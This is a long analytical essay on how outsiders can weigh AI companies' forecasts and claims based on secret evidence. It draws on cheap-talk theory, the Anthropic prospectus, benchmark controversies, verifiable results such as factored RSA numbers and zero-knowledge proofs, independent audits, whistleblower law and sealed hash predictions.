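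People in experiments are more honest than the model predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2005) found that speakers revealed more, and listeners relied on them more, than even the most informative outcome in the theory allows. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* found that people still departed from the theory when they could write messages in their own words, and that the freer wording helped speakers more than listeners. People may be more willing to lie when billions of dollars depend on the answer than they are in a laboratory game.

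### Motives in both directions

The model assumes that the listener knows which way the speaker is biased and by how much, but even the direction of an AI company's bias can be unclear.

| Motive | Usual effect on claims | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raising money | Bolder | Investors pay more for a company that seems close to something enormous |
| Hiring | Bolder | Researchers want to work where the breakthrough will happen |
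| Share price | Bolder | Staff and founders own shares |
| Liability | Quieter | A lawyer can use a written warning to show that the company knew of a danger |
| Regulation | Usually quieter | Alarm can lead to new rules, though a company may want rules that hurt its rivals more |
| Secrecy | Quieter | An announcement tells competitors that a method works |

The same person can have a motive to boast about what a model can do and to keep quiet about what went wrong in its safety tests, so a listener should consider each claim separately.

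Speaking about danger can also harm a company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company had already experienced some of this. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

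### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Trading began on 19 November. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), the sale comprised 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion.

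Factual claims in a registration statement carry legal risk. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, people who buy the shares can sue everyone who signed the statement, and every director, if it contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. The buyers generally don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, or even that they read the document.

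Courts don't usually treat an honest opinion, such as a forecast, as false just because it turned out wrong, although it can mislead if the speaker hides facts that undermine it. An American "safe harbour" also protects many company forecasts that carry suitable warnings. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits this protection to companies that already have a duty to report to investors, and it excludes first sales of shares. Anthropic therefore couldn't use it for the prospectus but can use it for many forecasts it makes now.

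Outside the prospectus, an executive who knowingly tells an interviewer something false risks a fraud suit. The listing has increased that risk for lies about facts, such as how much of the company's code Claude writes, because far more shareholders could now sue and their losses can be calculated from a daily share price. An executive who sincerely gives a foolish date for AGI still faces little legal risk.

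Companies also face much greater legal penalties for leaving out a risk than for including an unlikely one. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Direct Message News argues that Anthropic included the warning because securities law requires it. If so, the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's leaders think a catastrophe is. Nolan also reports Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, which is better evidence because no law required him to give it.

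Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. *The State of AI* describes a dilemma that could explain this. If the company describes the risk as its staff do, opposing lawyers can use the filing as an admission that its main product may be catastrophically dangerous, but if it uses milder words, its staff publicly contradict it. The filing's tone is therefore a poor guide to what the company's leaders privately believe.

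### The charge of hype

Critics argue that claims about imminent AGI are mainly a way to raise money. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a version of this case in *The AI Con* (2025), and Gary Marcus has made another for years.

The strongest version of the argument starts from the companies' need for cash. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Investors will fund that only if they expect something far more valuable than today's software. Company leaders can promise such a product at little risk, because they choose the definition of AGI and can set a new date when the old one passes.

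Warnings of danger can serve the same purpose, because they imply that the technology is very powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed. Under that condition, Anthropic would not have to slow down until they did. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would favour it.

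The critics also have a precedent. In the 2010s, executives with driverless cars to sell made promises with dates attached.

| Speaker | Promise | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | A ride service using cars without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford's driverless-car partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
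| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | They provided almost none |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car |

All four promises were too early, and breaking them didn't always hurt those who made them. Tesla's share price rose about eightfold in 2020, even though the million robotaxis promised for that year did not appear.

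Driverless cars did arrive, however, and by February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American urban areas. People who decided around 2020 that the technology would never work were also wrong, as were some earlier sceptics who had nothing to sell. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across traffic as an example of something very hard to program. Six years later, Google revealed that its self-driving cars were driving on public roads.

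Someone who extended Brin's five-year forecast to eight years in 2012 would have been right about the first public rides. The same adjustment would have left Zimmer's forecast far off, because a company has to do much more to replace most of its drivers than to get one car to work. The official's question about her clerks is more like Zimmer's forecast.

### What a motive does not show

A motive to exaggerate makes the engineer more likely to say "soon" when "soon" is false, which moves his likelihood ratio towards 1. At exactly 1, his statement is no evidence either way, and the official should stay at the 10% she started with. She should go below 10% only if he were less likely to say "soon" when it was true than when it was false, and wanting to sell software doesn't make him so. "Of course he'd say that" is only a reason to ignore him and look at other evidence, though people who say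 it often conclude that he is wrong. The record so far is also a reason not to dismiss company leaders' forecasts, which were often late but closer than those of most other groups.

The charge of hype is also impossible to refute if confident and frightening forecasts both count as marketing. A more useful version is that companies make bolder claims in public than in private. Anthropic did the opposite in August 2026, when its public statement about how much AI was speeding up its research sounded more modest than its confidential report.

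The prospectus gives mixed evidence for the critics' charge. It plays danger down, which Anthropic would be unlikely to do in a document for investors if fear were its sales pitch, unless its lawyers insisted. However, Mowshowitz also reports that the filing presents AI that improves its own successors as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The critics would expect this kind of bold claim about capabilities. Their charge seems weaker for warnings of danger than for promises of progress.

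The critics have interests too. Marcus writes books and a newsletter for readers who doubt the industry, and Bender and Hanna, whose book calls AI a con, would have trouble selling a sequel that argued the opposite. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and strict safety rules could hurt the start-ups that investors like him fund. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that uses a different approach, so he now gains if investors share his doubts. Academics who can't afford to train large models have a reason to hope that size isn't what matters.

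These sums are mostly tiny compared with Anthropic's, but people also care about having been right in public. The critics' motives, like the engineer's, are a reason to trust their claims less, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

A listener can make some use of speakers' opposed motives. Wolitzky explains that, in theory, two biased speakers will both report honestly if the listener responds to any disagreement by doing something they would both hate. The official can't make that threat. But if the engineer and a hostile critic agree that current software can't handle disputed planning applications, neither one's motive explains the agreement.

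### Who pays for the tests

A listener might prefer test scores to anyone's opinion, but interested parties can influence those as well.

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, the mathematics test that appears in many of the forecasts above. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the test, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have insisted on telling the contributors.

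When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 the following April, it scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the December version, and OpenAI may have given its own model more computing power. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, so OpenAI was right that progress in mathematics was fast. An outsider in December 2024 still had good reason to give the 25% score less weight than one from a test that OpenAI had neither paid for nor seen.

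Meta's case was worse. In April 2025 it released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta mentioned in the small print that the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said after he left that the team had used different models for different tests.

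*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the same site before the release. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score can mislead people even if the company tunes nothing. If 27 models are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best score will typically be about two standard deviations above the average, so the published model will seem better than it is.

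Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that funders support testing outside the companies. Complete independence is hard to achieve. The researchers themselves used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft of their report, which they then checked and revised. Independence removes one motive for bias but doesn't ensure good judgement, and outside testers still need the companies' permission to see unreleased models.

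### Believers join and doubters leave

Even if nobody exaggerated and every test were fair, a company's staff could be too optimistic as a group, because people choose where to work partly based on what they already believe.

Suppose 1,000 researchers all have the same public information and give honest estimates of when AI will do most office work. Those who expect it soonest are the most eager to join an AI company.

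| Estimate | Researchers | Number who join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 250 | 100 |
| 15 years | 250 | 50 |
| 25 years | 250 | 25 |
| 35 years | 250 | 10 |

Those who join estimate 12 years on average, and the rest estimate almost 22. The whole gap comes from who applied, although a listener comparing the two groups might think the company's staff had seen something secret.

Departures from AI companies can widen the gap between insiders' and outsiders' views. Someone who stops believing that AGI is near has less reason to put up with the long hours, and may go back to a university. People who worry about safety also leave. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build AI in their own way. Those who remain talk mostly to each other, so they come to share assumptions that none of them has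 tested.

Many researchers who expected rapid progress left universities for companies, which offered them more computing power and much higher pay. As a result, surveys of academics tend to overrepresent people who weren't convinced that progress would be rapid.

A survey from 2012 and 2013 offers some evidence of such sorting. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI, and 2050 among the most cited AI researchers. Few conference-goers can have had secret information that the leading researchers lacked, so most of the ten-year gap probably came from who chooses to attend such conferences.

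Researchers' backgrounds can also affect their forecasts. In Grace's 2016 survey of researchers who had published at the same conferences, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 30 years among those from Asia and 74 years among those from North America.

Answers differed less by employer in the later LEAP panel, where members from industry gave much the same answers as academics and economists. But "industry" includes many firms that don't build frontier models, and members had volunteered for a panel that favours patient forecasters. The clearest outliers are the heads of the frontier companies, who also have the most to gain. Asking ordinary staff at those companies for their current estimates and what they believed before they joined would give a better comparison.

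Sorting doesn't always make a group less reliable. People who joined OpenAI in 2019 tended to believe that larger models would keep getting better, which many academics doubted, and they were right. A company that attracts such people may have staff who are better judges as well as more optimistic. The official can tell good judgment from optimism only by checking how their earlier forecasts turned out.

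### Paying to speak

An insider's statements are most informative when they go against his own interests, because people rarely say such things unless they believe them. Courts are more willing to accept second-hand testimony about such statements for the same reason. When Sam Altman said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, his remark deserved more weight than his usual optimism because he was running a company that needed their money.

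Warnings of danger are harder to interpret, because an AI executive who says that his product may become dangerous also tells investors that it is powerful. By contrast, a tobacco executive who admitted in 1960 that cigarettes cause cancer would have been very convincing, because the admission could only hurt sales.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms in May, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned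 shares and would not do so. The company dropped the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

He didn't know that when he refused, so his refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere. Someone who was only pretending to worry would have signed. But his strong conviction doesn't show that his evidence was good, and sincere people can be wrong, as Hinton was about radiologists. Kokotajlo refused so that he would be free to criticise how OpenAI behaved, and a person who expected AGI in 2045 might have wanted that too. Giving up the money may also have seemed easier to him than it would to most people, since money matters less to someone who thinks the world is about to be transformed.

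His view probably didn't come from access to OpenAI's secrets. He had already published a scenario of rapid AI progress in 2021, the year before he joined. What he saw inside may have made him more confident or just left his view unchanged.

The agreement also affected what outsiders heard from everyone else. Most former employees stayed silent, and many of them had promised to keep quiet. Until May 2024, outsiders might have taken this silence as a sign that they had few complaints. An employee who thought OpenAI was reckless had the same reason to say nothing as one who thought it was overselling its technology, so nobody can tell which way the silence misled people.

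Kokotajlo now has a different interest, because he runs a non-profit known for predicting fast progress, and longer forecasts would make it less newsworthy. In early 2026 he again spoke against his interest, this time about the forecast itself, when he said that his median date for the full automation of programming was 2029, two years later than in *AI 2027*.

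## How a claim based on secret evidence can be made credible

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was good evidence that he meant what he said, but a listener also needs to know whether an insider's evidence is reliable. Suppose the city official asks the engineer for the test results behind his five-year forecast, and he says they are confidential. She has to decide how to interpret his refusal to share them, and whether he could convince her without revealing them.

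### What silence tells a listener

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence is a bad sign when a speaker could prove his claim at no cost. Suppose companies' products score between 0 and 100 on a test of clerical work, with every score equally likely, and a company can show its result but can't fake it. If an official assumed that silent companies scored 50 on average, every company above 50 would show its result. The silent ones would then average 25, so every company above 25 would show its result. This continues until every company scoring above 0 has a reason to show its result.

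Real listeners don't reason this far. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory in a laboratory and found that people were not suspicious enough of silence.

The theory also assumes that everyone is free to speak. Suppose a share q of companies can't show their results, however good, because a contract forbids it or a rival would learn too much. Let c be the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the official assumes when she hears nothing. Companies that are free to speak will do so if they scored above c. The silent group then consists of a share q with an average score of 1/2 and a share (1 − q)c with an average of c/2. Her assumption is right only if c is the average of the whole silent group, which gives:

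c = √q / (1 + √q)

If a quarter of companies can't speak, c is 1/3, so she should treat silence as a score of 33 rather than 0.

The inference changes more when results are dangerous, because companies then hide their best ones. Suppose they keep every score above 80 secret for safety but are free to show the rest. The same kind of calculation gives an average of 43 for the silent companies, but about two thirds of them scored below 43 and a third scored above 80, and the official can't tell from a company's silence which group it is in.

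A sudden silence can be more informative. American physicists began holding back papers on nuclear fission in 1940. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, who expects the best new code-breaking methods to stay unpublished and thinks a blackout in academic journals would be "a tell-tale sign". Flyorov could draw his conclusion only because the physicists had published freely before. If the engineer's company has never published such results, the official can learn very little from its silence now.

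Someone judging a claim based on secret evidence should ask how much the person making it could show without causing harm. That person can often prove that they have a result while hiding how they got it.

### Results that anyone can check

On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to split RSA-896, a 270-digit number, into its two prime factors. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only if nobody can do this to the much larger numbers it relies on. RSA-896 has 896 binary digits and comes from a public list of challenges that is more than twenty years old. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and both factors. A computer can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second, and anyone with a pocket calculator can check the last three digits. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

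Someone else chose RSA-896 long before Weis factored it, so he can't have picked two primes and multiplied them. A listener therefore doesn't have to trust him or Anthropic to believe that he had the factors. But the factors don't show how he found them, or how much of the work Claude did. A researcher who had factored another challenge number, RSA-260, 16 days earlier wrote in a viral post that he had used "good old pencil and paper". Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, asks whether he really did. He had in fact used an AI coding agent, but the factors would have been the same either way. Nor do the factors of RSA-896 show that larger numbers can be factored. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, explains that ordinary computers still can't factor RSA-2048.

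Computers can check mathematical proofs in a similar way. A program called Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had understood it yet. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

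By the following month, companies routinely released Lean certificates with their proofs. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thinks these certificates verify a proof to a much higher standard than journals normally demand. He expects some people to keep denying the results anyway, for instance by seizing on small differences between the Lean and English versions.

Differences between a formal statement and the original claim can matter, though. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly wrote a formal version that covered only even numbers up to 100, the proof checker Lean would accept a proof of it, and the real conjecture would still be open. An expert therefore has to read the formal statement to check that it matches the conjecture, even though nobody has to follow the proof.

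The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses this problem in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), which covers two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other improves attacks on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anyone can easily check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it forges signatures. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, so a formal proof helps, but experts still have to check that it proves the right thing. Anthropic could describe both attacks openly because, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected systems in use.

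When the result itself is dangerous, a speaker can sometimes use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls looked the same to her, she would be right only half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

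Researchers at Google used this idea in spring 2026. They had found a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with nearly 20 times less hardware than earlier estimates. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published their estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* but withheld the circuits, the instructions an attacker would need. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof that they had circuits of the stated size.

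About two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits published its own proof, which appeared to beat Google's on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the firm had exploited bugs in Google's software for producing the proof and had made no scientific discovery. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand, but anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the code as well as the mathematics.

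Even a flawless proof of this kind reveals that a solution exists. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, later pointed out that a problem becomes easier once people know it has a solution.

### Showing the evidence to a few people

An insider who can't publish anything may be able to brief experts whom outsiders trust. Anthropic did this with results about lattices, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" standards that should withstand quantum computers. It gave the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November 2026 and released them publicly on 30 November.

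In the meantime, false claims that someone had broken RSA spread on social media, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a result, called it very significant but said it did not concern RSA. A day before the release, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break.

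The new Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) alongside the papers. According to the assessment, the attack would need far more computation than attacks that were already infeasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would be far too few.

Outsiders could now compare Kobeissi's remarks with the papers, and he had been right, which is a reason to believe him next time. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, had also been almost certain that there was a real discovery, but he had heard many worse rumours that he could neither trace to a source nor dismiss. Unlike the unknown source of a rumour, a named expert who says he has read a paper risks his reputation if he describes it wrongly.

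One of the worse rumours turned out to have some basis. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that there had been a new and valid discovery. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

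| Question | Public answer by 6 December |
| --- | --- |
| Is there a real weakness? | Yes |
| Which algorithms does it affect? | Some in current use, not named |
| Is the damage partial or complete? | Not stated |
| Does an attacker need a quantum computer? | Whitehouse declined to say |
| Does it affect the post-quantum standards? | No |
| When did the companies find it? | "In recent months" |
| Is the public in immediate danger? | No |

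Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how people speculated in the absence of public details, some fearing that banks would become vulnerable within days or weeks.

Two companies and two governments had vouched for the discovery, but they were not four independent sources. The companies told the US government, and Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) gives no explanation of how the British had checked it. The agency employs people who could spot a mathematical error, so its confirmation adds some credibility. Separate discoveries by two rivals add more, although the joint statement leaves open whether they found the same weakness.

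These organisations' actions are also evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. The move costs money, and outsiders can partly check it, because anyone who connects to a company's servers can see which encryption they offer. The British agency, however, kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. It would probably have set an earlier deadline if it expected criminals to use the weakness soon.

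The reassurance about immediate danger deserves somewhat less trust than the claim that a weakness exists. The companies had reasons to prevent panic, and Johnson notes that they also argued against restrictions on their cryptographic research. But Whitehouse had less to gain from a false reassurance, which a wave of thefts would soon have exposed.

Someone forecasting AI can learn from the statement without knowing which algorithms are weak, though a bank needs that detail. The statement is good evidence that unreleased models can help find new flaws in mathematics that specialists have studied for decades. This was not very surprising after the proofs the companies had published that autumn.

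### Testers and auditors

A company chooses what to show in a private briefing, but outside testers can choose their own questions, which makes it harder for the company to hide a weakness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before their release. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart examined a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that testers could routinely get around the model's safeguards. This finding was unfavorable to Anthropic, the model's developer, so its publication suggests that the testers could speak freely.

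METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in 2026 also suggests that METR is independent, but readers had to rely on its judgment for the parts that Anthropic redacted.

Competitors can also test each other. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models that summer. A competitor has the necessary skills and little reason to flatter. However, the models were already public, and a company that publishes harsh results about a rival can expect the same in return.

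Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the year to do so, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. Some auditors may therefore start work before they know what standard to apply.

The value of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with 473 factories in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid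 them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited began to pollute less. An AI company that picks its own auditor is in the same position as the factories that continued to choose and pay theirs.

### Penalties for lying and protection for staff

A law can penalize false claims even when outsiders can't check them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless they speak in good faith and have reasonable grounds. The largest developers must also publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The same law requires the quarterly reports on internally used models.

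The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company that earns tens of billions a year. The official also can't read the quarterly reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. Buck and Anders describe the reporting duty as a weaker version of the "radical transparency" that Kokotajlo has proposed, but they think there is currently no political will for extreme versions.

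The protection for employees may do more for credibility than the fines. SB 53 bars companies from punishing staff who assess or manage these risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Suppose 20 such people know that a company's safety claim is false, and each has a 5% chance of speaking out. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so their silence is only weak evidence that the claim is true. If legal protection raises each person's chance of speaking out to 15%, the chance of complete silence falls to 4%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the claim rises from about 3 to about 26, assuming that nobody would object to a true claim. (It rises less if the employees take their cue from each other.)

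This does little to answer the official's question. The law covers catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and a sincere but foolish forecast about office work does not violate it.

### Sealed predictions

A forecaster who can't yet show any evidence can still prove later when he made the forecast. In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers an anagram of a sentence announcing what he had seen around Saturn. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a different sentence, about two moons of Mars. An anagram is therefore weak proof of what was forecast, because its author can choose among several meanings afterwards.

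A cryptographic hash solves this problem. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string. The engineer could post the string now and the text in five years, and anyone could then run the function on the text to confirm that it produces the posted string.

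A hash can give away the text behind it if the text is easy to guess. Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed in November, posted a hash of the title of its main lattice paper so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson reports that Michael DeBono then recovered the title by having two AI models guess plausible ones. A forecast such as "AGI in 2027" would be much easier to guess than the title of a mathematics paper. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it.

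A dishonest forecaster can also post many hashes and open only one. Ten yes-or-no questions have only 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone could post a hash of each set, perhaps from different accounts, and later appear skilled by revealing the one that got all ten right. To prevent this, forecasters could register their hashes in one place under their own names, and readers could count every unopened hash as a wrong prediction. Once the date has passed, a forecaster usually has no reason to hide a correct prediction, so Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies and silence again suggests that the prediction was wrong.

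A hash proves only that someone had a certain text by a certain date. It doesn't show that the person had good evidence, and the official learns nothing from it until the person reveals the text. But it would let people with secrets build a track record. An OpenAI employee who had seen the early version of o1 in November 2023 could have published the hash of a forecast about reasoning models without revealing what the forecast said. By releasing the text a year later, the employee could have shown outsiders how much the company's staff had known.

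### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company, in 2003. She said its technology could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, and by 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion. Its directors included two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. Theranos said it had to protect its trade secrets, and it published almost no data for other scientists to examine.

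In October 2015 John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. Tyler Shultz, a former employee and the director's grandson, was among the people who had raised concerns. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

Protecting trade secrets gave Theranos a reason to hide how its machine worked, but not how accurate it was. An investor could have asked 50 volunteers to give blood to Theranos and to a hospital laboratory on the same day, and compared the results. Agreeing to this would have revealed no trade secrets, so a refusal would have been strong evidence that the technology didn't work well. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York later made a similar comparison with 60 volunteers, who bought the tests as customers, and found that Theranos reported abnormal results 1.6 times as often as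 two large competitors.

The famous directors were no substitute for such a test. They knew about diplomacy and war, and a distinguished person's support is weak evidence if that person couldn't have recognised a fault. The cryptographers Anthropic briefed, by contrast, had spent their careers on the subject and could examine the mathematics.

AI companies differ from Theranos because millions of people use their public models and can see what those models do. A claim about an unreleased model is more like Holmes's claim, but the official can ask for the equivalent of the blood test. She could give the engineer 100 old planning applications, with the names removed, whose correct outcomes she knows, and watch his company's new model process them. This would reveal the model's answers but not how the company trained it. If the engineer refused even this test, she would have good reason to doubt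 him.

### When the testers are secret too

A test is less useful to outsiders if they don't know what the testers did. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models for up to 30 days before their release. In November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

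Suppose a company announces that its model passed this process. If 95% of sound models and 20% of flawed ones pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of almost 5 in the model's favour. If 90% of flawed models pass, the ratio is about 1.06, and a pass is hardly evidence at all. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The government could help by publishing its procedures and the share of models that fail, while keeping dangerous details secret.

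The British confirmation in December had the same weakness. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those questions were for the NSA. Secret checking is better than no checking, but the forged Niger documents are a reason for caution, because outsiders recognized the forgery soon after seeing the documents.

### From what a model can do to what will happen

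All of these methods except the sealed prediction concern something that already exists, such as a pair of factors or a model's test score. A hash can prove that a forecast was made earlier, but readers still have to wait to see whether it was right.

The cryptographers' assessment of the lattice attack contains both kinds of claim. They could estimate from the mathematics how much computation the attack would take today. They also thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon, but left open whether these would ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards in practice. Their briefing had given them the papers but no evidence about future discoveries.

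The step is much longer for the official. Suppose she sees a 40% chance that software will be able to do all of the clerks' tasks within five years. If it can, she sees a 60% chance that a supplier will sell a reliable version in time, and if one does, a 40% chance that the council and the unions will let it take over the work. Multiplying these gives about 10%, the probability she started with. Now suppose the engineer proves beyond doubt, using her own planning applications and an honest auditor, that his company's unreleased model can already do everything the clerks do. The first figure becomes 100%, and her estimate rises to 24%. To move her much further, he would need evidence about suppliers, unions and the city council, and his company's secrets include very little of that.

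## Combining the forecasts and acting on them

Suppose 100 people tell the city official how likely it is that software will be able to do her clerks' work within five years. Ninety of them say 10%. The other ten, who have information the rest lack, say 90%. The average is 18%, still close to the majority's forecast. If she knew who the ten were, she could give them more weight, as the earlier formulas do. But all 100 say they are well informed, so she needs a method that doesn't require knowing in advance whom to trust.

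### Scoring experts on known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke set out one such method, the "classical model", in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Analysts have since used it to estimate the risks of nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets.

Each expert answers the real questions and ten or more "seed" questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For every quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, meant to be the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These figures mark out four ranges, and for a well-calibrated expert the true values fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

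Let N be the number of seed questions, sᵢ the share of true values that landed in range i, and pᵢ the share that should have. The weight is then:

weight = calibration × information

calibration = the chance that a χ² variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

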